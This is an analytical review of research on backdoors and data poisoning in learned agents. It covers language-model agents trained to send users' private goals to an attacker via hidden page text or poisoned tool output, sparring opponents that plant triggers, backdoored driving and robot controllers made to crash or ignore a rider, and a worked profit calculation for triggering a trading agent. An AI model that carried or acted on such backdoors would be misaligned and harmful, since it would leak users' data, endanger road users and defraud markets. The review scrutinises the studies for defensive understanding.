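The publisher of a base model controls its training completely, but loses control once a developer downloads the model and fine-tunes it for a task the publisher may know nothing about. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether a backdoor survives this fine-tuning. They studied language-model agents, not robots or trading systems. They used two benchmarks, τ-Bench, which has customer-service tasks in which the agent calls software tools, and WebArena, which has tasks on websites. The backdoor was designed to make the agent send the user's private information or goal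 to the attacker's server.

The researchers made backdoored models by poisoning 50% of the training data for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. Such high rates are reasonable for a publisher, whose training data nobody else sees. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data alone. After as many as 5,000 clean examples, the trigger still worked in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks. Only 70 of those examples came from the airline tasks used in the test, so most of the fine-tuning had little to do with the agent's new job. The WebArena test was stricter, because the clean data came from the same collection that the researchers had poisoned, but the trigger still worked every time.

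The backdoors in *BACKDOORL* also survived fine-tuning, though in a weaker form. Both results are probably due to clean data containing no triggers. Robot developers fine-tune published vision-language-action models in much the same way. But the payload here was a single software call, and the experiment doesn't show whether a learned movement would survive as well.

### A share of the training data

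A contributor to a fixed dataset can add examples but cannot change other people's examples, the training program or the finished weights. The contributor might be a company that sells recorded drives, a paid robot operator or a volunteer who uploads demonstrations to a shared collection. They have to know the format the developer's system uses to record observations and actions, but this format is often public.

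Boisvert and colleagues tested this attacker too. For WebArena, they started with about 45,000 recorded steps of web browsing. They copied some of these steps, added an invisible page element containing harmless-looking text to each copy, and changed the recorded action to one that sends the user's goal to the attacker. With 454 poisoned steps, or 1%, the fine-tuned agent sent the goal to the attacker in 99.1% of tasks. The fewest poisoned steps that had any effect was 225.

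On τ-Bench, which had 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 produced the payload in 1% of tasks, but 100 produced it in 97%. Because the jump is so steep, the exact threshold probably depends on details of the training. The two benchmarks also differed in both the number and the percentage of poisoned examples needed. Throughout, the poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, and four models meant to screen out harmful content flagged fewer than 8% of the poisoned examples.

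The backdoor was much easier to plant when the trigger resembled natural text. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a readable trigger of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) worked in 98.2% of WebArena tasks, while a random-looking string of the same length worked in 8.4%. Larger models were more vulnerable on τ-Bench, where 200 poisoned examples produced the payload 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time in models with 7 to 32 billion.

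The evidence for robots is weaker. In Baffle, an earlier attack by Gong and colleagues (2024), the attacker trains a deliberately bad policy, records its behavior and mixes the recordings into the dataset. When Dai and colleagues ran this attack on their simulated robots, it succeeded only 37% of the time on average, even with 10% of the data poisoned, and it reduced normal performance to 79%. The success rate probably understates Baffle's effectiveness, because Dai and colleagues counted only close matches to one particular action, whereas Baffle aims to make a robot perform badly in general.

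### The place where demonstrations are recorded

Some attackers can't add to the dataset but can alter the environment where someone else records it. Developers of language agents often have a large model, the teacher, carry out tasks, and then train a smaller model, the student, on the recordings. An attacker who controls a website or tool that the teacher uses can hide an instruction there, which may make the teacher misbehave. The recording then shows the hidden text followed by the malicious action, and the student learns to connect them. The attacker has to guess where the teacher will go and which instructions it will follow.

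Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. For τ-Bench they used a tool that pretended to log compliance information, and 200 of the 4,000 resulting examples contained the malicious action. For WebArena they placed hidden text in web pages. Other models labelled the recordings and discarded poor ones, but 1,242 poisoned examples out of 54,000 got through. After training on these recordings, the student models took the malicious action in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and about 92% of WebArena tasks when they saw the same text.

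The trigger in this experiment is the injected instruction itself, so a clean model may also obey it. Before fine-tuning, the students obeyed it in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. Fine-tuning made them obey it reliably, so the attack is a mixture of prompt injection and a backdoor. Part of the increase may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the poisoned recordings. The WebArena student completed fewer than 1% of its tasks beforehand, and a model that can hardly use a website may also fail to carry out an attacker's instruction on one. Comparing it with a student trained on clean recordings would separate the two effects.

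This attack is harder to imagine with human demonstrators. A person driving a car to record training data will not obey a line of hidden text. The attacker could provoke a reaction, for instance by cutting in to make the driver brake, but braking is then the correct response and teaches the controller nothing harmful. The risk is therefore greatest when a model produces the demonstrations.

### A sparring partner that loses on purpose

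The Supply-Chain Backdoor attack of Liu and colleagues requires the least control over training. Developers sometimes train a new agent by having it play against one trained by somebody else. In this attack, the attacker supplies the opponent that the developers download. That opponent sees only what any opponent would see and makes only legal moves. It cannot tamper with the victim's observations, rewards or learning algorithm, but it can control how hard it is to beat.

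The opponent usually plays to win, but at random moments it gives a signal by doing nothing for four steps. The attacker's desired payload is for the victim to do nothing for four steps as well. A small network infers the victim's moves from changes on the screen with over 99.5% accuracy. If the victim responds as desired, the opponent deliberately loses until it has given away a set amount of reward. Otherwise, the opponent goes back to playing normally.

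The victim's reward records are accurate, because it really does score the points. Its learning algorithm gives part of the credit for them to the idle steps that came before. Suppose for simplicity that the payload lasts one step and earns an immediate reward of r_b, while the best normal action earns r_a. The victim learns the payload if

$$r_b + \gamma V_{\text{gift}} > r_a + \gamma V_{\text{play}}$$

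where V_gift is the value of facing an opponent that is about to give points away and V_play is the value of facing one that is trying to win. *SleeperNets* removes the future value from the record. The sparring partner has to change the future itself, and can do so only as far as the game's rules allow.

The attacker trains the opponent in advance. Liu and colleagues trained its losing behaviour against ten practice players that were trying to do badly, so that it would lose to anyone. In Pong the opponent avoids the ball, in Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the other player's fist, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall.

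They tested the attack on these three Atari games with two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, and two types of network. The convolutional network saw the ten most recent frames, and the recurrent one (an LSTM) could also retain information from earlier frames. The table gives the trigger success rate (how often a signal at a random moment produced the payload) and the average return of the PPO agents when the opponent signalled in 0%, 10% or 30% of its steps.

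| Game and network | Trigger success, PPO | Trigger success, DQN | Return, no signals | Return, 10% signals | Return, 30% signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, convolutional | 34.4% | 31.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong, recurrent | 48.0% | 39.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing, convolutional | 35.0% | 33.8% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, recurrent | 91.3% | 86.5% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround, convolutional | 67.3% | 53.4% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
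| Surround, recurrent | 83.2% | 84.4% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The paper's abstract reports a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% loss of return. The success rate exceeded 90% in only one of the twelve combinations and averaged 57%. The return fell by more than 80% only when the opponent signalled on 30% of its steps. At 10%, the recurrent PPO agents lost 18% of their return in Boxing and half in Surround. An additional network was trained to pick the most damaging moments to signal. The opponent's pauses did no harm by themselves, since a clean Pong agent scored 19.4 against an opponent that paused 30% of the time and 18.9 against one that did not.

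The attack is better suited to games in which the players interact closely than to Pong, where a player can do well while ignoring the opponent. This fits the inequality, because an opponent with more influence over the victim's return can give the victim more reward. The recurrent networks probably learned the payload more easily because they could connect an idle moment with points that came much later.

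In this main experiment, Liu and colleagues set the "trigger injection probability" to 3% and say this corrupts 3% of the data. But in their pseudocode, this is the probability of starting a signal at each step of normal play. Read literally, that means a signal starts about every 33 steps. Each signal lasts four steps, so signals would take up about a tenth of the victim's training, and the deliberate losses would add to that.

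Liu and colleagues also claim that the victim's training looks normal, but the evidence for this is mixed. With a setting of 1%, matches in Surround lasted 1,837 steps on average, compared with 1,241 in clean training. With 3%, the convolutional PPO agent in Pong scored 15.3 against an opponent that gave no signals, while a clean agent scored 18.9. In a simple pushing game with continuous movements, the normal return fell from −24.4 to −42.7. A developer could notice these differences by comparing them with a clean run, but might miss them if they had only trained against the malicious opponent.

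The attack can also work through a teammate. In a four-player volleyball version of Pong, Liu and colleagues had a malicious partner punish the victim for failing to respond to the signal, and the trigger then succeeded 42% of the time. Fine-tuning against normal opponents helped a little, lowering the attack's success rate against the recurrent PPO agent in Surround from 83.2% to 69.5% after 128,000 more steps.

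The attack did nearly as well as *BACKDOORL* with much less access. *BACKDOORL* had a success rate of 93.6% on Boxing when Liu and colleagues limited it to 3% poisoned data. But the attacker has to persuade the developer to run the opponent as a program, because it must keep count of the reward it has given away and switch between behaviours. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary neural network does not quite allow for this. A developer who accepts only network weights would therefore block this version of the attack, though the imitation method in *BACKDOORL* suggests that a recurrent network might be able to copy such a program.

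Liu and colleagues mention self-driving cars and automated trading only as examples of where the attack might matter, and their experiments include neither. The nearest equivalent in driving would be a downloaded model that controls the other cars in a traffic simulator and could reward the victim by making room for it. That is probably worth much less than a free point in Boxing, because a car's return also depends on the road and on every other driver, so V_gift would be only slightly higher than V_play. Liu and colleagues also cite 2.6 billion downloads of pre-trained models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but that total covers models of every kind and doesn't show how many developers train against downloaded opponents.

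### Someone must still show the trigger

A backdoor does nothing until someone presents the trigger to the deployed controller, and an attack that needs little access during training can need a lot at run time. InfrectroRL requires only a model file, but its trigger is a set of exact pixel values. Dai and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the robot's state readings while it is running. The objection about the training server applies to the car as well, because someone who can write to a car's sensor data could already cause a crash by erasing an obstacle. With that access, a backdoor might still make the crash easier to cause, since altering a few numbers takes less work than faking a convincing scene.

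When the trigger is another agent's behaviour, the attacker needs no such access. The opponent in Boxing only has to stand still, and the driver in Yu and Liu's simulation only has to change lanes. Outsiders can often place text in the web pages and tool outputs that language agents read.

The person who shows the trigger doesn't have to be the one who planted the backdoor. Liu and colleagues point out that any opponent who knows the trigger can exploit the victim, so the planter could sell or share it. But someone who publishes a backdoored base model or sparring partner may not know which products developers have built with it, and an attacker on the road also has to encounter a car that has the backdoor.

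The table lists the attackers by their access to training and gives the run-time access that the experiments assumed.

| Attacker | Training-time access | Run-time access | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder or dishonest developer who controls training | Reads and changes everything needed | Alters observations (*SleeperNets*) or plays against the victim (*BACKDOORL*) | Strong in simulation; weak in a test on a physical robot |
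| Supplier of a software component | Changes observations, actions and rewards through code | Alters pixels | Moderate: six Atari games, with success from 23% to 100% |
| Someone who alters finished weights | Changes the model file; *TrojanTO* also needs some recorded runs | Alters pixels or state readings | Strong in Atari games; moderate for simulated robots |
| Publisher of a base model | Full control before release, none during fine-tuning | Puts text where the agent will read it | Strong for language agents on two benchmarks; untested there on robots |
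| Contributor to a fixed dataset | Adds examples | Puts text where the agent will read it; alters state readings (Baffle) | Strong for language agents; mixed for simulated robots |
| Someone who controls the place of recording | Changes what the teacher sees | Puts the same text in front of the student | Moderate for language agents, and partly ordinary prompt injection |
| Supplier of a training partner | Makes legal moves during training | Makes legal moves against the deployed agent | Moderate: games only, with success from 31% to 91% in the main tests |

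## What could a trigger make a car or robot do?

In simulation, triggers have made automated cars hit the vehicle ahead, start traffic jams, swerve, and brake for no reason. What we can conclude about real cars from these results depends on the type of test. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change what it observes next. In an open-loop test, the experimenter plays recordings to the controller and scores its predictions, so its decisions don't affect the next frame.

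### A staged rear-end collision

*Stop-and-Go* is a closed-loop simulation of a controller meant to smooth the traffic around it. When cars follow one another round a ring road, small differences in speed grow until some cars have to stop, even though nothing is in the way. One automated car that drives steadily can damp out these stop-and-go waves. Wang and colleagues simulated a single-lane ring 230 metres long with 21 vehicles. Their controller chose its car's acceleration based on the position and speed of that car and the one ahead. Its reward was higher when all the vehicles drove close to a desired speed and changed speed little. The clean controller removed the waves in about 50 seconds, after which traffic flowed at roughly 3.8 metres per second, or 14 kilometres an hour.

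To plant the backdoor, the attacker records the clean controller's responses to 80,000 situations and adds 800 triggered situations with a harmful response. The attacker then retrains the controller on the mixture and gives it to the user. The trigger is a combination of the automated car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. At run time the attacker drives the car ahead, so they control its speed directly and have some influence over the other two values, because the automated car reacts to the car in front.

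A trigger made of speeds and positions has to be one that traffic can produce, whereas an attacker can draw any pattern of pixels. A car can't go faster than drivers go on an open road, and it can't overlap the car ahead. These limits vary between drivers and vehicles, so Wang and colleagues estimated them from simulated traffic and required the triggers to respect each limit with a probability above 95%.

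For the crash, they also chose situations in which the attacker would have an ordinary reason to brake. In their model of human driving, each gap has a matching speed:

$$\phi(d) = \frac{d - d_{\min}}{T}$$

Here d is the distance to the car ahead, d_min is the smallest distance without a collision, and T is the driver's reaction time. A driver going faster than φ(d) slows down. With 3 metres to spare and a reaction time of one second, for example, a driver going faster than 3 metres per second will brake. The attacker waits until their own car is close enough to the one ahead that a driver would brake, and the automated car is following closely behind.

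The payload is an acceleration a that closes the gap g within a short time τ:

$$v_{\text{AV}}\,\tau + a\tau^2 > g + v_{\text{lead}}\,\tau$$

At the centre of the trigger region, the automated car is travelling at 4.02 metres per second, 2.36 metres behind a car travelling at 1.99 metres per second. The payload makes the automated car accelerate at 0.66 metres per second squared. With τ set to one second, the condition puts the automated car 4.68 metres from its starting point and the car ahead at 4.35 metres, so they collide. (The usual formula for constant acceleration halves the acceleration term, in which case the cars would only just touch.) Once the condition holds, the gap keeps shrinking, so the trigger stays active until the crash. The attacker therefore doesn't have to keep a signal on display, whereas Kiourti and colleagues kept their patch visible.

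In the test, the attacker's car slowed to about 2.2 metres per second for one second. The automated car, 2.17 metres behind and travelling at 3.99 metres per second, accelerated and hit it. A clean controller in the same situation braked hard and avoided the collision. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with 20 different starting arrangements of traffic, and the car crashed every time. When the attacker did not slow down, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one. The largest loss of normal reward they report is 1%.

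Wang and colleagues also simulated a ring with two lanes and 21 vehicles in each, on which the controller could change lanes. The trigger samples were centred on a speed of 4.49 metres per second for the automated car, 2.37 for the car ahead, and a gap of 2.56 metres. In the demonstration, all three measurements were 15% to 24% lower. The car then accelerated at only 0.09 metres per second squared, although it had been trained to accelerate at 0.69. It still crashed, because it was close behind a much slower car and did not brake. This suggests that the payload weakens as the measurements move away from the trained values, and that a weak payload can still cause a crash. They describe one crash on this ring and give no success rate.

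The other payload starts a traffic jam. On the single-lane ring, the automated car was travelling at 4 metres per second, about 13 metres behind the car ahead, when that car slowed slightly. The automated car braked at 2.1 metres per second squared, whereas the clean controller would have accelerated gently. It sped up again a few seconds later, but human drivers react late and compensate by braking harder, so the disturbance grew as it passed back through the traffic. Within about 25 seconds the stop-and-go waves had returned, and some cars came to a halt. An investigator would struggle to trace such a jam, because the waves travel away from the car that started them.

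Wang and colleagues also prove that the number of trigger samples the attacker needs does not grow with the complexity of the traffic system. The proof concerns how accurately the samples describe quantities such as reaction times, not how many examples a network needs to learn the trigger. The guarantee is also very loose. The formula requires about 1.8 billion samples to keep the error below a tenth of a quantity's range, whereas the experiments used 800.

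The crash in *Stop-and-Go* is a low-speed bump, with the cars' speeds differing by about 2 metres per second. Such a bump could support a false insurance claim, since the attacker only needs to be hit from behind, but it is not evidence about crashes at motorway speeds. The simulator also gave the controller exact speeds and positions instead of camera or radar measurements, and it did not include a complete vehicle with redundant sensors.

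### Several cars as one signal

Chen and colleagues tested a backdoor activated by the coordinated movements of two cars. The controllers were trained offline, meaning on a fixed set of recordings, and drove on simulated maps that included crossroads and roundabouts.

Working out by hand where two cars must be at every moment is slow, so Chen and colleagues describe the trigger in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen:

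$$\Phi = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{F}_{[t_i^s,\,t_i^e]}\;\mu^{i}_{\text{reach}}$$

μ is true when car i is inside a chosen area of the road. F means this must happen at some point between the start and end times in the brackets, and the large ∧ means it must happen for every car. Software simulates the attacking cars with ordinary rules for keeping in lane and overtaking, then scores how closely their paths fit the formula. If the score isn't positive, the software changes the cars' starting positions and speeds at random and tries again. Like the limits in *Stop-and-Go*, the driving rules exclude movements that a car could not make.

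The researchers poisoned 10% of the data and used a sudden left turn as the payload. When the two cars passed together, every run failed. When one car passed and another overtook, the controller failed to reach its destination in 89% to 100% of runs, depending on the map. When one car braked suddenly while the other overtook, the controller failed in 56% to 90%. These ranges are more reliable than the figures for individual maps, because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which results belong to the medium map and which to the hard one. The rates also include failures unrelated to the trigger, since clean controllers failed in up to 23% of runs. With sudden braking as the payload, the failure rates were between 53% and 100%.

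The attack's effect depended on the learning method. On the hard map, a controller trained by plain imitation failed in 31% of runs with the trigger and 35% of runs without it, so the backdoor had no visible effect there. A controller trained with a method designed for safer driving, which chooses its actions partly at random, failed in 65% to 73% of runs with the trigger and 15% to 34% of runs without it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness sometimes leads the controller away from the payload.

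They assume that the attacker works for a company that labels driving data and can edit the recorded actions and rewards. As evidence, they note that well-known driving datasets credit outside labelling firms. But a worker who draws boxes around cars in an image may not have permission to change the steering record, so the examples support only part of the assumption.

The attacker also needs the trigger to be rare in ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues looked for their trigger patterns in recordings of American roads from 2005 and 2006, and found that two cars passing together accounted for 0.13% of passing manoeuvres. They conclude that this trigger is uncommon, but it may still be too common for an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden. If other vehicles passed an automated car fifty times a day, the car would meet this trigger by chance about once a fortnight, and a fleet of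 a thousand cars would meet it dozens of times a day.

The researchers also tried to make the backdoor respond only to cars passing at 60 miles an hour, but it activated at speeds from 25 to 80. This wide range makes the trigger easier to perform and accidental activation more likely.

In limited weather tests, Chen and colleagues imitated fog by setting 5% of the distance readings to zero and rain by reducing the grip of the tyres. The trigger still caused failure in 89% of runs in fog and 100% in rain. The weather affected normal driving more, with the backdoored controller failing in 39% of untriggered runs in fog and 45% in rain, compared with 15% in clear weather. All of these tests were closed-loop, but they were run in simulation and without a full set of redundant sensors.

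### Graffiti and a change of language

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which answers questions about camera images, such as whether it is safe to continue. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, planted a backdoor in two versions of one such model, with 235 million and 769 million parameters. The trigger has two parts: graffiti that an image generator adds to a wall in the camera image, and a question asked in another language, such as Chinese instead of English. The payload is a fixed phrase at the start of the model's answer.

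The payload appeared in 75% of triggered tests on both models when 2.5% of the training data was poisoned, and in all of them when 10% was. The paper's abstract gives a 90% success rate at 10% poisoning, but that figure is the larger model's average over three poisoning rates.

Separate tests of the two parts show that the change of language was much more effective than the graffiti. A backdoor triggered only by the foreign-language question succeeded 85% of the time on the smaller model and 95% on the larger one. With graffiti alone, the average success rates were 30% and 12%. On the larger model, adding graffiti to the change of language lowered the average from 95% to 90%.

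The two parts of the attack require different access. An outsider could paint the graffiti but couldn't translate the question, because it comes from a passenger or the car's own software. The graffiti by itself usually failed.

Wang and colleagues report almost no false activations, and none on the larger model. They measured these on clean examples, which contain neither the graffiti nor the foreign-language question that make up the trigger. To show that the backdoor needs both, they would have to take a model trained on the combined trigger and ask it foreign-language questions about scenes without graffiti. If the language alone is enough, a passenger who prefers Chinese might set off the backdoor.

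The success rates are all multiples of 5%, as they would be if the test used only 20 triggered examples. If the sample was that small, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true rate of about 85%.

They also claim that the backdoor improves the model's normal answers. Some scores for how closely the wording matches reference answers rose, but two others, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, fell in every setting. None of these scores measures how well a car would drive. The whole test was open-loop. They added graffiti digitally to recorded images and the model produced text, so the results are evidence that the model can learn the trigger, but not that a vehicle would act on it.

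### A rider who disappears from the forecast

A video world model predicts what a camera will see next. A driving system can pass that prediction to a second network, the action module, which plans a path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked such a system by poisoning only the world model.

Their training clips have eight frames. The model sees the first four and learns to predict the last four. In the poisoned clips, the researchers added an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet to the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, so those still show an empty road. The model learns that this kind of rider is about to disappear. Its predictions look realistic because every future frame in its training data is a genuine recording.

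The researchers then trained the action module on correct, unaltered driving paths, using the poisoned world model's predictions as input. The module learned to rely on these predictions, as intended, but they were wrong about one kind of rider.

The table gives the share of test clips in which the rider was missing from all four predicted frames, in which the planned path continued forward when the car should have slowed or stopped, and in which both happened. The last two rows show how often a lookalike set off the same behaviour.

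| World model | What the context shows | Rider erased | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yellow rider in every frame | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | Yellow rider in every frame | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | Yellow rider in every frame | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned | Yellow rider, sometimes in only some frames | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |
| 5% poisoned | Rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
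| 5% poisoned | Yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The clean system also lost the rider in nearly a fifth of clips, so the backdoor added about 74 percentage points at the higher poisoning rate. In 93% of the clips where the poisoned model erased the rider, the planned path was also unsafe, which supports the explanation that the error passes from the forecast to the plan. The poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on normal video quality and path prediction, so those checks would not have revealed the problem.

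Shuai and colleagues take the lower figures for riders in blue and yellow bicycles as evidence that the trigger is specific. But the poisoned model lost a rider in blue almost twice as often as the clean model lost the rider in yellow, so some of the danger probably extends to people who resemble the trigger. It is hard to say how much without the clean model's results on the same lookalikes.

The rider who triggers the backdoor is also the person the car would endanger. To cause a crash at a particular time, an attacker would have to put a rider in front of the car. In a city where many delivery riders wear yellow, the backdoor would activate without the attacker's involvement, probably soon after the car went into service. The design is therefore better suited to indiscriminate harm or sabotage of a manufacturer than to an attack on a chosen victim.

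*BadDreamer* is an open-loop test on recordings from a single front camera, with a rider added by image editing. It did not measure closed-loop collisions and makes no claim about vehicles with several kinds of sensor. On a real road, the rider would appear larger in each frame as the car approached. The trigger might stay active until the collision, or the rider might soon look so unlike the poisoned clips that the forecast would include the rider again. A recording can't show which would happen, because the simulated decision to continue doesn't move the car closer to the rider.

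### Objects and joint angles as triggers for robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction as input, and often also the robot's own state, such as the angle of each joint and how far the gripper is open. An attacker can put a trigger in any of the three. Depending on the robot's task, the trigger might make the robot drop an object, pick up the wrong one or swing an arm into the person beside it.

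An outsider can easily use a visible object as a trigger. *FlowHijack*, an attack on vision-language-action models, uses everyday objects as triggers and includes a test on a real robot arm. Someone with access to the room could put such an object on the workbench without touching the robot's software. But the robot has to recognise the object wherever it is placed, and a hand or a shadow may hide it. An ordinary object may also set off the payload if somebody happens to leave it there.

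A trigger made of joint angles works in darkness or when the robot's view is blocked, because sensors inside the joints measure the angles. An inspector who looks round the room will also find nothing unusual. An attacker without the access to state readings that *TrojanTO* assumes can't set the angles directly, but might start the robot from a particular posture, push its arm, or place the object it must pick up so that the robot has to reach in an unusual way.

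The robot must also be able to reach the combination of angles, much as the speeds and gaps in *Stop-and-Go* have to be possible in traffic. An attacker who chooses each reading separately may pick a posture that the robot's joints do not allow. The trigger would then work only if the attacker altered the readings.

The payload can also switch off a joint-angle trigger, because moving the arm changes its angles and may take it out of the posture that activated the backdoor. A trigger object on the bench stays in view while the arm moves, unless the arm covers it or knocks it over. A joint-angle trigger therefore better suits a payload that does its damage in one step, such as opening the gripper, or a model that plans several movements and carries them all out before checking its state again.

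*SleeperNets* mostly failed in the physical test by Huang and colleagues, so either kind of trigger may work less well outside a simulator. A trigger might work better on a robot arm bolted to a bench, because the arm's view is more predictable than that of their wheeled robot.

### Between the trigger and the wheels

None of the four driving studies shows a controller picking up a trigger through real sensors and then crashing a car. The two closed-loop studies gave their controllers clean measurements from a simulator, and the two that used real camera images were open-loop. None of the four tested a complete vehicle with redundant sensors.

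Distance and lighting affect triggers that depend on appearance. A distant rider covers only a few pixels, and glare or a passing van can briefly hide the rider. As a rough indication of the effect, the combined failure rate in *BadDreamer* fell from 86% to 65% when the test included clips that showed the rider in only some frames. Triggers based on movement don't rely on appearance but need accurate measurements. In *Stop-and-Go*, an error of half a metre would be more than a fifth of the gap at which the crash begins.

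A car that combines cameras with radar or laser scanners may resist some triggers, depending on where the backdoor is. If it is in the network that interprets the camera images, as in *BadDreamer*, the other sensors may still detect the rider, and a planner that gives their readings enough weight will brake. If the backdoor is in the part that decides how to drive, combining sensors could help the attacker. The trigger in Chen and colleagues' attack is the movement of real cars, which better sensors would measure more accurately. The same applies to the gap and speeds in *Stop-and-Go*.

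Many driving systems also use separate modules to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. A planner with a fixed rule against entering occupied space could reject a swerve into another car even if a learned component proposed it, and an independent emergency brake might prevent some of the remaining crashes. The controllers in the two closed-loop studies went directly from observations to steering or acceleration, so nothing checked the payload before the car carried it out. Chen and colleagues leave modular systems to future work.

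A system with separate modules is still at risk, because each learned module can have its own backdoor. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attacker's driving pattern made a poisoned module mispredict where a car would go. A planner that follows its rules may still choose a dangerous path if given a false prediction. *BadDreamer* has the same weakness, since its action module learned only from correct driving. To catch the error, the planner would need information about the rider that did not come through the poisoned model.

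## What could a trigger make a trading agent do?

A hidden trigger could make a trading agent place a large order at a moment the attacker chooses. An attacker who has bought or sold beforehand could profit from the resulting price change, so the motive is clearer than for most attacks on cars and robots. Researchers have tested parts of this attack, but none of the studies below covers the whole attack, from a trigger in the market to the attacker's profit.

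### Where the learned model sits

An automated trading system has four parts. A data feed supplies prices, orders and news. A forecasting component estimates how the price will move, a decision component turns the estimate into an amount to buy or sell, and an order-placement program sends the orders to an exchange.

In the simplest design, only the forecast comes from a learned model. A backdoor in that model can falsify the forecast but cannot place trades directly. If a fixed rule buys only when the predicted rise exceeds the cost of trading, the backdoor can cause a purchase only by predicting a rise above that cost, and the rule still sets how much to buy.

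A reinforcement-learning trader uses one network to turn market data directly into trades. The Bitcoin agent in *SleeperNets* works this way, and its payload was to bet everything on a fall in price. An attacker can train such an agent to make a chosen trade, without having to guess how a separate trading rule would respond to a forecast.

A language-model agent can do even more of the system's work. It reads news and company reports as well as prices, reasons in text, and uses software tools to look up data and place orders. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adaptive agents, which choose their own tools and steps, from procedural agents, which follow a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. Some systems divide the work between several agents, such as analysts, a trader and a risk manager. These may all be copies of one model with different prompts, in which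 case every agent would have any backdoor in that model.

### Getting the trigger into the data feed

Exchanges publish orders and trades, so anyone with a brokerage account can add to the data that a trading system reads. For example, an attacker could place and cancel small orders in a particular rhythm. This costs little because the orders can be cancelled before they trade. However, it works only on a system whose data includes individual orders, and other traders' orders will interrupt the rhythm.

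A price pattern reaches more systems, including those that store only one price a minute. The attacker has to trade to produce it, and pays for each trade. The pattern also has to last long enough to appear in the victim's data, so a ten-second pattern won't work on a system that reads only daily closing prices.

For a language-model agent, the trigger could be an unusual phrase in a press release or social-media post. The text could be true and dull, so that other traders ignore it. This is probably the cheapest of the three routes, if the victim's feed includes the source.

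For any of these routes, the attacker must know which stock the victim will trade and roughly when. Whoever plants the backdoor can fix some of this during training. Someone who later pays to learn the trigger could show it to the agent once and watch for a burst of orders, although a busy market might hide them.

### A worked example of the profit

Suppose a stock trades at $50, and a backdoored agent buys 200,000 shares when it sees a particular price pattern. The attacker slowly buys 40,000 shares beforehand, produces the pattern, and sells those shares at a steady rate while the agent is buying.

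To produce the pattern, the attacker buys and resells 24,000 shares at a loss of 5 cents each, or $1,200 in total. Buying and selling the 40,000-share holding also costs 7 cents a share, including fees and the effect of the attacker's purchases on the price. Every 10,000 shares of net buying raise the price by 5 cents.

The victim buys 200,000 shares and the attacker sells 40,000, so net buying is 160,000 shares and the price rises by 80 cents. Because the attacker sells throughout the rise, the average sale price is 40 cents above $50. The profit is

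$$\Pi = q\left(\frac{\lambda(Q-q)}{2} - c\right) - K$$

where q is the attacker's holding, Q is the victim's order, λ is the price change per share of net buying, c is the trading cost per share and K is the cost of the pattern. With these numbers,

$$\Pi = 40{,}000 \times (0.40 - 0.07) - 1{,}200 = \$12{,}000$$

The table keeps the attacker's holding at 40,000 shares and changes only the victim's order. In every row, the attacker sells the whole holding at once.

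| Victim's order | Attacker's average sale price, compared with $50 | Attacker's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 shares | 40 cents higher | $12,000 gain |
| 80,000 shares | 10 cents higher | Breaks even |
| 20,000 shares | 5 cents lower | $6,000 loss |
| None, because the trigger fails | 10 cents lower | $8,000 loss |

The attack is therefore profitable only if the victim's order moves the price by more than the attacker's costs. If a limit outside the model caps the order at 20,000 shares, the attacker loses money even on a single share, which would sell for only 5 cents more on average and costs 7 cents to trade. The attack also fails in a stock that many people trade. If the same 200,000-share order moved the price a tenth as much and the other costs stayed the same, the attacker would lose $2,400.

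The attacker can profit even if the trigger sometimes fails. An attacker who gains $12,000 when it works and loses $8,000 when it fails makes money on average if it works more than 40% of the time. An attacker who can wait and sell slowly after a failure could profit at a lower success rate.

The market in the example is thin, but not implausibly so. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulate a market where selling about $12 million of stock over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, an effect they compare to that in a thinly traded stock. In the example, about $8 million of net buying raises the price by 1.6%.

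Harming the victim is much easier than profiting from the attack. If the price returns to $50 afterwards, the victim has overpaid by 40 cents a share, or $80,000 in total. Most of that money goes to other people who happened to be selling. An attacker who only wants to hurt the victim doesn't need to own any shares and pays $1,200 for the pattern.

### False forecasts

*BackTime* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is, as far as its creators know, the first published backdoor for models that forecast many related series at once. They attacked models that use the last 12 steps of a set of series to predict the next 12. Each poisoned stretch of training data contains four steps of trigger, then seven steps of the pattern the attacker wants predicted, such as a rise and a fall, so the model learns to predict that pattern after the trigger.

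The attacker first trains an ordinary forecasting model and picks the moments it predicts worst, because a preliminary experiment showed that these were the easiest to poison. A second network then generates a trigger to fit the data just before each chosen moment. To train that network, the attacker repeatedly updates a stand-in forecasting model on the poisoned data and adjusts the triggers to bring the stand-in's predictions closer to the pattern the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim will use.

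Lin and colleagues poisoned 3% of the moments in 30% of the series. Poisoning a moment changes 11 steps, so the attack could alter up to about a tenth of all recorded values.

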